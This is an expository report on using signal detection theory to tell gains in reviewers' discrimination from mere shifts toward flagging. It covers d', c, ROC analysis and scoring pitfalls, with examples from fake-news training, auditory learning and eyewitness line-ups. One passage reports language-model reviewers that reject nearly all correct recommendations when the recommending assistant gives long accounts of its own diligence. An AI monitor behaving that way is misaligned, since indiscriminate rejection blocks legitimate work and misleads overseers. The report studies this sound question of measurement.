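# Sensitivity and Response Bias in Measuring Gains from Reviewer Training

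## Hits, false alarms and the two ways to catch more errors

Many jobs involve looking for problems, such as factual errors in a draft or tumours in a scan. Some courses and games are meant to make people better at this, and the usual evidence that they work is that people catch more errors after training than before. That can happen in two ways. People may get better at telling flawed items from sound ones, an ability psychologists call *sensitivity* (or discrimination or, in research on fake news, discernment). Or they may become more willing to flag any item, flawed or sound. Psychologists call this overall willingness *response bias*. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, provides a separate measure for each.

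Suppose a test mixes 100 flawed items with sound ones. A reviewer flags 50 of the flawed items before training and 70 after. What did the reviewer learn?

Those two numbers can't settle it, because they only cover the flawed items. Somebody who flags everything on the test will catch 100 out of 100 and may know nothing at all. The sound items matter too, which makes four possible outcomes:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it |
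|---|---|---|
| **Flawed item** | Hit | Miss |
| **Sound item** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct rejection rate is 1 − F, so they add no further information.

Suppose two reviewers each catch half the flawed items before training (H = 0.50) and wrongly flag one sound item in five (F = 0.20). After training, both have H = 0.70, but F rises to 0.375 for Reviewer A and stays at 0.20 for Reviewer B. An evaluator who counts only catches will report the same 20-point gain for both, even though A now wrongly flags nearly twice as many sound items as before.

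Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes from New York University, gives a good example of the problem with counting only hits. A commission in Boston reviewed 10,000 medical cases and found that doctors had handled 100 of them very badly. Patients sued in only 20 of those 100. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, among others, concluded that patients don't sue doctors enough. But that conclusion rests on the 100 bad cases alone. If patients had also sued in thousands of the other 9,900, the country would have a very different problem, and the count for the bad cases would still be 20 out of 100.

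### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory holds that competent reviewers sometimes flag sound items and pass flawed ones because the evidence is noisy. Each item makes some impression of wrongness on the reviewer, such as a date that looks off or a shadow on a scan with an odd edge. Flawed items tend to make a stronger impression than sound ones, but some flawed items look fine and some sound ones look suspicious. The same scan can even strike the same doctor differently on a second look. Heeger calls this variation internal noise, as opposed to external noise such as a smudge on the film.

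We can draw two overlapping bell curves over a horizontal axis that shows how fishy an item seems. The left curve shows how often sound items make each strength of impression, and the right curve shows the same for flawed items. A reviewer sees only how fishy an item seems, not which curve it came from, so the simplest policy is to flag everything beyond some point on the axis and pass the rest. That point is the cut-off, or criterion. The hit rate is the share of the area under the flawed curve that lies to the right of the cut-off, and the false alarm rate is the same share for the sound curve.

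If the reviewer moves the cut-off to the left, more of both curves falls to its right, so hits and false alarms rise together, but the reviewer is no better at telling flawed items from sound ones. If instead the two curves move apart or get narrower, they overlap less, and the reviewer can catch more flawed items without flagging more sound ones.

Heeger's radiologists show what a difference in cut-off looks like in practice. Two doctors with equally good training look at the same CT scan, so they have the same information. One thinks that a missed tumour may cost a life while a false alarm costs only a routine biopsy, and reports tumours freely. The other dislikes unnecessary surgery and reports fewer. (Who has the better policy depends on what each mistake costs and how common tumours are, which the curves alone can't tell anyone.)

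### Calculating d' and c

Calculating sensitivity and response bias from these two curves requires assuming that both are normal and equally wide. This assumption can't be checked with only one hit rate and one false alarm rate. In their widely used tutorial, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) call the equal-width part "particularly suspect". If the widths differ, the measure of sensitivity is also affected by response bias.

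We accept the assumption for now and measure every distance in standard deviations. The centre of the sound curve is at 0, and the centre of the flawed curve is to its right at a distance d' (pronounced "d-prime"), the usual measure of sensitivity. When d' = 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing. We call the cut-off k.

The formulas use a function, z, which converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. z(0.50) is 0 because half of the area under the curve lies to the left of the centre. z(0.20) is −0.842 because a fifth of the area lies to the left of that point. Spreadsheets have z built in (NORMSINV in Excel).

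A reviewer with false alarm rate F has a fraction F of the sound curve to the right of the cut-off, and this puts the cut-off at k = −z(F). The same reviewer has a fraction H of the flawed curve to the right of the cut-off, and since that curve has its centre at d', this puts the cut-off at k = d' − z(H). Both expressions describe the same point, so:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

For response bias, the natural reference point is midway between the two centres, at d'/2. The curves cross there, so an item that makes exactly that impression is as likely to have come from one curve as from the other. The usual measure of bias, c, is the distance from that midpoint to the cut-off:

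c = k − d'/2 = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A reviewer with c = 0 has no bias toward or against flagging. A reviewer with a positive c is reluctant to flag, and one with a negative c flags readily. Older papers often report a different bias measure, β, which is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the cut-off. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors now recommend c instead.

With z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(0.375) = −0.319, the example comes out like this:

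| | H | F | d' | c | Cut-off, measured from the centre of the sound curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers, before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Reviewer A, after training | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.84 | −0.10 | 0.32 |
| Reviewer B, after training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Reviewer A distinguishes flawed items from sound ones only as well as before, but now flags items on weaker evidence. Reviewer B has become better at distinguishing them.

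B's c fell from 0.42 to 0.16 even though B flags sound items at the same rate as before. The cut-off hasn't moved relative to the sound curve, but the flawed curve has moved. That shifted the midpoint between the curves, and c is the cut-off's distance from that midpoint. So a study that finds d' up and c down hasn't necessarily found that people also became more willing to flag. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, warn more generally that measures of response bias change when the cut-off moves, but also when the curves move under a fixed cut-off. This applies to A as well. A may have lowered the cut-off, or the course may have left it alone and made every item, flawed or sound, seem about half a standard deviation more suspicious. The hit and false alarm rates would be identical in both cases,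 so "A flags more of everything" is a safer description than "A flags on weaker evidence", which is an interpretation.

The formulas don't give a finite result when a reviewer flags none of 20 sound items, because F = 0 and z(0) is minus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov say it works reasonably well to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of flawed and sound items, before dividing. The false-alarm rate then becomes 0.5 out of 21, or about 0.024.

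### The same ambiguity outside the textbook

Changes in response bias like Reviewer A's occur in many fields. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that hypnosis sometimes helps people recall more but also makes them "remember" more things that never happened, so the extra recall may only mean that hypnotised people are more willing to report memories. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because they become more reluctant to reject items rather than because they get worse at seeing faults.

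Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found both kinds of change in one experiment. They had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, first in practice with feedback and then in a test without it. Some participants worked alone, and others had various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Sensitivity rose between practice and test in every group, which is the kind of gain reviewer B made. The groups that saw an AI recommendation also had a lower c than the group that worked alone, by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the design, so they said "present" on less evidence. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference in c. The evidence for that difference is stronger than the evidence that sensitivity didn't differ between groups, because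 each person judged only 20 sets of words, and d' from so few trials is a rough estimate.

A more lopsided case comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, where the reviewers are language models and not people. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, and some of the recommendations contained a planted error. The researchers varied how long an account of its own diligence the recommending assistant gave. Hit rates barely had room to move, going from 99.3% with no account to 100% with the most elaborate one. In the most susceptible model, meanwhile, wrongful rejections of correct recommendations went from 58% to 96%. Somebody scoring that model on caught errors alone would call it a nearly perfect reviewer, when by the end it was rejecting practically everything. (The other models varied a lot, and two of the five hardly changed.)

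### The ROC curve

A graph can also show the difference between A and B, without using c. It plots F from 0 to 1 along the bottom and H from 0 to 1 up the side, so a reviewer's results on a test are one point. If sensitivity stays fixed while the cut-off moves, the point traces a curve that bows upward, called the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the cut-off is so far to the right that the reviewer flags nothing, to the top right corner, where it is so far to the left that the reviewer flags everything. For a reviewer who is purely guessing, the curve is the straight diagonal. The better the reviewer's sensitivity, the further the curve bulges from the diagonal towards the top left corner, which represents all hits and no false alarms.

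The curve for d' = 0.84 runs through these points, among others:

- F = 0.05, H = 0.21
- F = 0.20, H = 0.50 (both reviewers before training)
- F = 0.375, H = 0.70 (reviewer A after training)
- F = 0.50, H = 0.80

So A moved along the same curve. A could have caught 70 errors out of 100 on the first morning, without the course, if told to flag more items. If A had flagged half of the sound items, the catches would have gone up to 80.

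B moved to a higher curve, with d' = 1.37, where a false alarm rate of 0.20 corresponds to a hit rate of 0.70. B could now also get results that were impossible on the old curve. If B accepted A's false alarm rate of 0.375, B would catch about 85 of the 100 flawed items. Or B could go back to catching only 50 and wrongly flag about 9% of sound items instead of the original 20%.

The area under the curve, or AUC, sums up the curve in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. If a reviewer is shown pairs of items, one flawed and one sound, and asked to pick the flawed one, the AUC is the proportion of pairs the reviewer gets right. When the two curves of evidence are normal and equally wide, the AUC equals the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below d' divided by the square root of 2. Before training, both reviewers have an AUC of 0.72. Afterwards, A's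 is still 0.72 and B's is 0.83.

Researchers don't have to rely on that assumption if they collect ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe the method for a 7-point scale. Researchers first count every rating of 2 or more as a yes and calculate a hit rate and a false alarm rate, then repeat this with cut-offs of 3 through 7. One person's ratings therefore give six points on the ROC curve, instead of the single point from a yes-or-no test. The area under straight lines joining the points gives an AUC that doesn't depend on the shape of the curves of evidence, although it is somewhat too low when the ROC curve is bowed, because the lines run below the curve. Ratings also let researchers test whether the two curves of evidence are equally wide.

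### Which item counts as the signal

According to *Statistical Decision Theory*, the terms hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection go back to the Second World War and problems like whether to attack a possible enemy submarine. Researchers at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group worked out much of the theory's mathematics in the early 1950s, and *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied the theory to people trying to see faint lights. David Green and John Swets's 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, made it a standard tool in psychology.

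A submarine is an obvious "signal", but in a pile of documents or news stories somebody has to choose what counts as one. This report treats the flawed item as the signal, so a hit means flagging a flawed item, and a *lower* c means *more* flagging. Stanislaw and Todorov treat industrial inspection this way, and so do Chen and colleagues. The same choice is natural in work on human oversight of AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) is about how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues of risk or problematic behaviour.

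Many studies of fake news do the opposite and treat true news as the signal. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, calculate the hit rate from real news that people judge to be real, though their example of a hit a few pages earlier is a fake story correctly judged fake. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also use true news. Outside news research, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal, so a positive c means a tendency to reject the AI's advice.

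If true stories are the signal, the hit rate is the share of true stories that people call true, which is 1 − F in the flagging convention. The false alarm rate is the share of fake stories that people call true, which is 1 − H. Because the normal curve is symmetrical, z(1 − F) = −z(F) and z(1 − H) = −z(H). Substituting these into the two formulas leaves d' unchanged and reverses the sign of c. The AUC doesn't change either.

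If reviewer A had been reading news stories, a paper might report that A's c rose from −0.42 to 0.10 and that A became "more conservative". In the flagging convention, the same answers give a c that fell from 0.42 to −0.10, and textbooks would call A "more liberal". For example, in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026) asked 19,037 people in 19 countries to rate claims about the war in Ukraine, and counted believing a true claim as a hit. The average c was 0.405, so people leaned towards judging claims false. With false claims as the signal, it would be −0.405.

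Some authors also omit the minus sign from the formula for c, as Stanislaw and Todorov mention, which reverses its sign again. So readers can't interpret "conservative" and "liberal" until they know what counted as a hit and which formula was used. It is quicker to check whether people flagged more or fewer of the sound items.

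## Why training makes people flag more without seeing better

After the course, Reviewer A flagged more flawed items and more sound ones, but was no better at telling them apart. Ordinary features of courses and their tests are enough to cause this, because they push people towards flagging, and one course can easily have several such features.

### Warnings that errors are common

In an experiment published in 2020, Clayton and colleagues gave people a general warning about misleading information on social media. Those who got the warning believed both false and true headlines less. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who cite the experiment, think that courses on fake news may have a similar effect. A game about manipulation may mainly remind players that many people can't be trusted, which would make them trust every headline less, whether or not they had learned to recognise any tricks.

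Specific warnings may do better. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* cites a meta-analysis by Blank and Launay of experiments in which people witness an event, come across misleading details about it, and later misremember what they saw. Warnings that identified the misleading details prevented more of these errors than warnings that didn't, and explaining how such details distort memory also helped. These experiments measured memory errors, not flags on sound items. Still, a warning that names a fault gives reviewers something to look for, instead of only a reason to flag, as a general warning that errors are common does.

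### Learning how many items are flawed

A course on spotting errors shows people a lot of errors. If three quarters of the practice items are flawed, a trainee who flags whenever in doubt will usually be right, and can pick up that habit without being told the proportion.

Wismer and Bohil (2017), in *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, studied how people learn such proportions ("base rates"). They had 84 students diagnose simulated patients with disease A or disease B from the height of a bar on a screen, which represented a test result. The heights for the two diseases overlapped so much (d' was 1) that even the best possible strategy would be right only 69% of the time when the diseases were equally common. After a warm-up with equal numbers of each disease, the researchers made A three times as common as B without telling the students. Half the students diagnosed each training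 patient and then saw the answer. The other half only saw each bar with its correct label. After every 60 training patients, both groups took a 60-patient test without feedback, for five tests in all.

Wismer and Bohil measured bias with β, which here means how strongly a bar had to favour the rare disease before the student would diagnose it. The best value is 1 when the diseases are equally common and 3 when one is three times as common as the other. Students who made diagnoses during training went from 1.03 on the first test to 1.70 on the fifth, while those who only watched reached 1.23. So students shifted their cut-off to favour the common answer, but by much less than was optimal, and they did it mostly by answering and finding out if they were right. In some conditions they also had to memorise digits straight after seeing each answer, which should have interfered with any conscious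 reasoning about it, but this made no difference to β. Wismer and Bohil conclude that the learning is largely implicit. If so, asking trainees whether they noticed that most of the practice items were flawed won't show whether it affected them.

We can apply a shift of this size to a reviewer, with flawed items in place of the common disease and d' still at 1. With no bias, the reviewer catches 69 of 100 flawed items and wrongly flags 31 of 100 sound ones. With a β of 1.70 in favour of flagging, the same reviewer catches 85 and wrongly flags 51. The 16 extra catches come entirely from the mix of the practice set. If the reviewer then starts a job where one document in fifty is flawed, they will flag too many, at least until experience there corrects the habit.

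Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, found a short-term version of the same effect. Listeners choosing between two sounds tended to favour whichever response had been correct on previous trials. When most practice items are flawed, the previous correct response is usually "flag".

People can also learn the proportion of fakes from the test itself. Maertens and colleagues (2021) studied the fake-news game *Bad News* using a test of 18 fake headlines and 3 true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that people don't know this proportion at the start of the pre-test, so they answer it without much bias. By the post-test they may have worked out that "fake" is nearly always the right answer, and so give it more often. In one of the experiments, people took the test five times over 13 weeks, for a total of 90 fake headlines and 15 true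 ones.

Lopsided tests can't fully explain the results for the games, though. Control participants who played Tetris took the same tests, and their answers shifted less than those of the *Bad News* players. A study of another game, *Go Viral!*, used equal numbers of true and fake items, and its players still became more willing to call items false.

### Scoring, and what the trainer seems to want

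The classic ways to move people's cut-offs in the laboratory are to change the proportion of flawed items and to change the rewards and penalties. Suppose reviewer A's test has 100 flawed items and 80 sound ones. The course designer thinks a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, so a miss loses five points and a false alarm loses one.

| | Misses | False alarms | Points lost (miss 5, false alarm 1) | Points lost (1 each) |
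|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before training | 50 | 16 | 266 | 66 |
| A after training | 30 | 30 | 180 | 60 |
| Somebody who flags everything | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Under the five-to-one scoring, A's score improves by a third although A's sensitivity hasn't changed. Worse, the person who flags everything without reading it beats A easily. Trainees who see their scores have every reason to move in that direction. (Five to one may be a fair reflection of the costs in some jobs. But then the score measures how well the trainee's cut-off suits the job, and it shouldn't pass for a measure of skill.)

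People also have their own views about which errors are worse. The listeners in one of Jones and colleagues' experiments were at first too ready to report a signal, and the researchers suggest that they may have thought a miss was worse than a false alarm, although nobody had told them so. Instructions can also make people readier to report. In the cognitive interview, a method for questioning witnesses, interviewers may ask them to "report everything". Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note that this probably makes witnesses report more false memories along with the true ones, as hypnosis can.

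People's cut-off for reporting what they see can also depend on who is listening. In 1949 McGinnies flashed words on a screen and found that people needed a longer look to report taboo words than neutral ones. McGinnies took this as a sign that the mind shields itself from upsetting words. Howes and Solomon objected a year later that people might see the word but not want to say "penis" in front of their professor unless they were sure.

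After a course on spotting errors, the pressure goes the other way. The trainer obviously hopes that trainees will find errors, so a trainee who wants to please or look attentive will flag the doubtful cases. The taboo-word experiment is only an analogy, and it doesn't show how large this effect is after a real course. But the effect would be hard to rule out with a control group that plays Tetris, because Tetris players have no reason to think the experimenter wants them to distrust headlines.

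### Feedback that says only right or wrong

Change deafness is the failure to notice that something has changed in a busy mixture of sounds. Irsik and Snyder (2019), in *Change deafness can be reduced, but not eliminated, using brief training interventions*, tried to train people out of it. In their first experiment, some listeners practised with simple feedback on their performance and others got no training. The trained listeners missed fewer changes afterwards, but their bias and their false alarm rate went up. In the second experiment the feedback was more detailed: it also identified what had changed. This time training improved detection and didn't affect bias. (The second experiment also had a group that practised without feedback and one that didn't practise.)

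A plausible explanation is that a listener who misses a change and is told only "wrong" learns that there was a change, but not which sound changed. The listener still doesn't know what to listen for, so the easiest adjustment is to say "change" more often. A listener who is told that the third instrument changed can listen for that kind of change next time. However, the two kinds of feedback were used in separate experiments, so the study didn't compare them directly.

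Simple feedback doesn't always have this effect. In *The impacts of training on change deafness and build-up*, Ball, Wisniewski and colleagues (2022) had ten people practise detecting when two sounds in a scene swapped places, with "Correct" or "Wrong" on the screen after each answer. Ten others practised a visual task. The next day both groups took the listening test without feedback. The trained group had a d' of 3.61 and the control group 1.95. Both groups leaned towards saying "same", but the trained group did so less (c was 0.17, against 0.40).

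The trained group gave fewer false alarms than the controls, even though its c was lower. Going by these averages, the trained listeners caught about 95% of the changes and gave false alarms on about 2% of the unchanged scenes, while the controls caught about 72% and gave false alarms on about 8%. As with reviewer B, c was lower because the curves were further apart. The groups were small, the difference in c was only just significant (p = 0.049), and there was no listening test before training. But the difference in d' was large, and it was just as large for sounds the trained group had never practised on.

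### Practice that lowers false alarms

Other laboratory studies also found that practice with simple feedback made people more accurate without making them flag more. Hussain and Bennett (2020), in *Perceptual learning of detection of textures in noise*, asked people to say whether a faint texture was hidden in visual noise. Participants did 560 trials on each of two days, with a texture present in half of them, and a high or low tone after each answer indicated whether it was right. Among the 77 people in the analysis, sensitivity rose, false alarms fell, and the criterion changed little. People who got a new set of textures on the second day also improved.

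In Jones and colleagues' experiment, listeners judged whether the loudness of a sound was fluctuating. They did seven sessions of 600 trials, again with a signal in half of them and feedback after each answer. At first they said "yes" too readily, but that bias had disappeared by the third session. The bias shrank in 10 of the 12 listeners.

But when the researchers calculated c in the usual way, listeners seemed unbiased at first and then more and more inclined to say "yes". An earlier study of vision had reported the same increase in bias. The listeners' bias seemed to grow because the fluctuations came in ten strengths, mixed at random. Listeners couldn't know how strong the next signal would be, so they had to use one cut-off for all of them. The usual c compares that cut-off with the midpoint for just one strength, and that midpoint moves as the listener improves, as reviewer B's did.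 Jones and colleagues therefore compared the cut-off with the one that would give the most correct answers over the whole mixture, and by that measure the bias shrank.

The same could happen in a test of reviewers, because some errors are glaring and others are subtle. Calculating c from the glaring errors alone may make trainees look more willing to flag when they have only become better at seeing those errors.

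Changes in bias can also distort estimates of learning in either direction. In a task where listeners chose between two sounds, Jones and colleagues attributed at least 13% of the improvement to reduced bias. In other cases, correcting for bias increased the estimated gain in sensitivity.

Both experiments had signals in half the trials, told participants the correct answer after each one, and ran for over a thousand trials. They also used faint patterns and sounds, so participants had no beliefs about how dishonest the material was. Practice alone therefore need not make people flag more. The risk comes from the warnings, unbalanced material and scoring that usually accompany a course, and perhaps from feedback that doesn't tell people what they missed.

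### A moved cut-off or moved curves

All the causes so far could work by moving the cut-off. But, as with reviewer A, the course may have made every item look more suspicious, which moves both curves and leaves the cut-off where it was. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that a change in c with no change in d' doesn't have to mean the cut-off moved, though researchers often assume it does.

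In one example from Witt and colleagues, two objects move towards each other on a screen and people say whether they bounced off each other or passed through. A sound at the moment they meet makes people say "bounced" more often. Grove and colleagues (2012) found that the sound changed c but not d', and concluded that it affected people's decisions but not what they saw. Witt and colleagues reply that c and d' would change in the same way if the sound made every pair of objects look more like they were bouncing.

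To show this, the researchers used the Müller-Lyer illusion, which nearly everybody accepts as perceptual. In this illusion, a line with outward-pointing tails looks longer than the same line with inward-pointing tails. They simulated ten observers who had to call lines of 5 cm and 7 cm "short" or "long". Each line's perceived length varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the observers said "long" whenever it exceeded 6 cm. The illusion changed c but not d'. When the researchers reran the simulation with the bias in the cut-off instead of the perceived lengths, c and d' were similar to their values in the first simulation.

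A shift of 0.8 cm shows why. Without any tails, the 7 cm line's curve is centred 1 cm above the cut-off and the 5 cm line's curve 1 cm below it, so H is 0.80 and F is 0.20.

- **The curves move.** Outward tails make every line look 0.8 cm longer. The centres are now at 7.8 and 5.8 cm, and the cut-off is still at 6 cm. The long line's centre is 1.8 cm above the cut-off and the short line's is 0.2 cm below it.
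- **The cut-off moves.** The lines look their true length, but the observer now says "long" above 5.2 cm. The long line's centre is 1.8 cm above the cut-off and the short line's is 0.2 cm below it.

In both cases H is 0.93 and F is 0.43, so c is also the same, because it depends only on H and F. Using a seven-point rating scale doesn't help, because moving both curves one way has the same effect on every point of the scale as moving all the cut-offs the other way.

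Modirrousta-Galian and Higham apply this to the fake-news games. In their reanalysis, players mostly became more inclined to call headlines false without getting better at telling true ones from false ones. If the players' cut-offs moved, the game hasn't taught them anything specific. Headlines look the same to them as before, but they are either more sceptical in general or have learned the test's proportions of true and false headlines. If the curves moved, the players now see signs of manipulation in true news too. They may be imagining these signs, or they may be right, because *Bad News* teaches people to spot emotional and polarising language, and real newspapers use plenty of both. In that case the game has successfully taught them to spot the technique, but the technique isn't a reliable sign of falsehood. The two accounts are extremes, and some mixture of them could produce the same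 data.

To tell perceptual bias from decision bias, Witt and colleagues suggest experiments that leave less room for biased decisions, indirect measures of what people perceive, and brain imaging. They also point out that the problem goes away if the "no signal" trials are really empty, because a perceptual bias then has nothing to act on in those trials and can move only the signal curve. In that situation, the false alarm rate is a safer guide to the cut-off than c. But even a sound document has dates, claims and a tone of voice, and a course can change how all of them look.

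For reviewers, a more practical test would be to vary the sound items. If a course teaches people to distrust emotional language, a researcher can include both emotional and flat true headlines. A general increase in scepticism, or a learned proportion of faulty items, should raise false alarms on both kinds. If trainees now see the taught technique where they didn't before, false alarms should increase mainly on the emotional headlines. Researchers could also ask people, before and after the course, to mark the passage that bothered them and say what is wrong with it. A reviewer whose cut-off has moved should give much the same reasons as before but act on them more often, while a reviewer whose perception has changed should give new reasons. Neither test is conclusive, because people can invent reasons for a flag afterwards. Telling trainees to flag less wouldn't distinguish the two explanations,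 since someone who sees faults everywhere can also hold back.

The distinction matters to trainers because the fixes differ. If reviewers' cut-off has moved, the trainer can tell them how common errors are, balance the practice material, or penalize false alarms more heavily in the scoring, without changing the lessons. If sound items now look flawed to reviewers, those measures may reduce the number of flags, but reviewers will still be suspicious of the wrong things. The trainer then needs to change the lessons by showing trainees plenty of sound items that have the suspicious feature and teaching them what distinguishes these from the flawed ones.

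## What common scores do when only the flagging rate changes

Most training studies report a simpler score than d' or an AUC, such as the percentage of items people got right. To test whether extra flagging alone can look like a gain in skill on such a score, we can hold sensitivity fixed, move the cut-off and see if the score changes. The table does this for Reviewer A, whose d' was 0.84 both before and after the course. Each row is a point on A's ROC curve, with the second row showing A before training and the third showing A afterwards.

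| F | H | H − F | H/F | Percent correct, 10% of items flawed | Percent correct, 50% flawed | Percent correct, 80% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 4.2 | 88 | 58 | 36 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 77 | 65 | 56 |
| 0.375 | 0.70 | 0.325 | 1.9 | 63 | 66 | 68 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 53 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 28 | 58 | 80 |

A score that depended only on sensitivity would be the same in every row, and none of these is.

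### Hit rate and percent correct

The same reviewer's hit rate ranges from 0.21 to 0.95 along the curve, depending only on how often they flag. Studies that test people only on flawed material can report only the hit rate. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes one that used short videos about manipulative techniques, such as the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. Participants then read a statement that used the technique and picked the technique from a list. Those who had watched the video did better than those who hadn't. But every statement was manipulative, so the study can't show whether the viewers would also have found false dichotomies in honest statements.

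Repeating such a study with more people doesn't separate sensitivity from response bias. Psychologists had found that witnesses who describe a criminal in words are then worse at picking that person out of a line-up. In 2014 Alogna and colleagues, working in 31 laboratories with more than 4,000 participants, found the effect again, though it was smaller. But every line-up contained the criminal, so we can't tell whether the witnesses remembered the face less well or only became warier of choosing anybody.

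Percent correct does take the sound items into account. If a fraction p of the test items are flawed, the share of right answers is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F). But how much each kind of mistake counts depends on the mix of items. A's score rises from 56% to 68% on a test where 80% of the items are flawed, which makes the course look excellent, but falls from 77% to 63% on a test where 10% are flawed, which makes it look harmful. When half the items are flawed, the score barely changes.

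The score can also change because the share of flawed items changes. If half the items in the pre-test are flawed but only 10% of those in the post-test are, a reviewer who stays in the second row goes from 65% to 77% without learning anything or changing any habit. A balanced test removes the worst of these problems, but a reviewer who moves from the first row to the second still gains 7 points on it by flagging more.

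### Hits minus false alarms

Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate looks like a fair correction for indiscriminate flagging. It would be one if reviewers worked in a particular way. Suppose a reviewer recognises a fraction k of the flawed items with certainty, recognises the same fraction of the sound items with certainty, and guesses on the rest, flagging a fraction g of those. Then:

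H = k + (1 − k)g

F = (1 − k)g

H − F = k

The guessing rate g cancels, so H − F measures what the reviewer knows. Under this theory, the ROC curve is the straight line H = F + k, parallel to the diagonal.

With two overlapping bell curves, the ROC curve bows instead, so H − F varies along it. H − F is small when the cut-off is far to the right, where few items of either kind cross it, grows until the cut-off reaches the midpoint between the two curves, and shrinks again beyond that. A's score hardly changed (0.30 to 0.325) only because A started on one side of the midpoint and ended near it. With the same sensitivity, a more cautious reviewer who went from F = 0.05 to F = 0.20 would nearly double the score, from 0.16 to 0.30. On a balanced test, percent correct is (1 + H − F)/2, so it has the same fault.

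The choice of H − F depends on whether real ROC curves are straight or bowed. For about thirty years, researchers who study reasoning assumed the curves were straight. In their experiments, participants judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and they tend to accept conclusions they already believe. The gap between how often they accept valid and invalid conclusions is wider when the conclusions are unbelievable. Psychologists took this to mean that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions, and built theories to explain why. In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit collected confidence ratings and found that the ROC curves were bowed. They concluded that people distinguished valid from invalid arguments equally well in both cases, but were more willing to say "valid" when they believed the conclusion.

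### The ratio of hits to false alarms

Of these scores, H/F changes the most with the cut-off. It falls from 4.2 at the top of the table to 1.2 at the bottom. A reviewer with A's sensitivity who flagged even less, at F = 0.01, would have a ratio of 6.9 while catching only 7 of 100 flawed items. By this score, A got worse during the course (2.5 to 1.9).

The ratio matters because of a dispute over police line-ups. In a photo line-up, a witness sees one suspect among five or more fillers, people known to be innocent who fit the description of the criminal. The police can show all the photos at once (a simultaneous line-up) or one by one (a sequential line-up). Researchers traditionally compared the two with the *diagnosticity ratio*, the rate at which witnesses pick guilty suspects divided by the rate at which they pick innocent ones. In 2011 Steblay and colleagues combined 72 tests and found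 a ratio of 7.72 for sequential line-ups and 5.78 for simultaneous ones. By 2013, about 30% of the US police agencies that used photo line-ups had adopted the sequential kind.

A jury would want to know the odds that a suspect is guilty after a witness picks them, which are the odds beforehand multiplied by H/F. According to the National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), this ratio is appealing if the most important aim is to avoid wrong identifications. But a procedure can raise the ratio just by making witnesses more reluctant to choose anyone, and then more guilty suspects go unidentified too. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* says research has shown that the ratio rises as witnesses become more cautious. If a procedure only makes witnesses more cautious, the police could get the same result by telling witnesses at an ordinary line-up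 to choose only when they are very sure.

Mickes, Flowe and Wixted introduced ROC analysis to the field in 2012, using witnesses' confidence ratings, and unexpectedly found that simultaneous line-ups were better. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* reports that later ROC studies have found either the same advantage or no difference. For older studies without confidence ratings, Mickes, Moreland and colleagues (2014) advise calculating d' instead of the ratio in *Missing the information needed to perform ROC analysis?*

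*The impact of fillers on lineup performance* describes objections by Wells, Smalarz and Smith to ROC analysis of line-ups. They argue that a line-up may do better than showing the witness only the suspect because fillers attract some of the wrong choices that would otherwise fall on an innocent suspect, not because the witness is better at distinguishing the guilty from the innocent. They also point out that a witness can pick the suspect, a filler or nobody, and that ROC analysis reduces these three responses to two. The usual area measure ignores the difference between picking a filler and picking nobody. In *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, Rotello and Chen (2016) examined several criticisms from supporters of the ratio and judged them either false or irrelevant to measuring accuracy. The objection about three responses doesn't apply to a reviewer who only flags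 or passes a whole document, but it would apply to one who has to say where the error is and might flag a flawed document for the wrong reason.

Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, compared an online mock-crime experiment by Ayala and colleagues (6,230 participants) with records from 348 Houston police line-ups. In the experiment, d' was 1.96 for simultaneous line-ups and 1.69 for sequential ones. In Houston, it was 2.93 and 2.03, but those figures are less certain because the researchers did not know which suspects were guilty and had to estimate this with a model.

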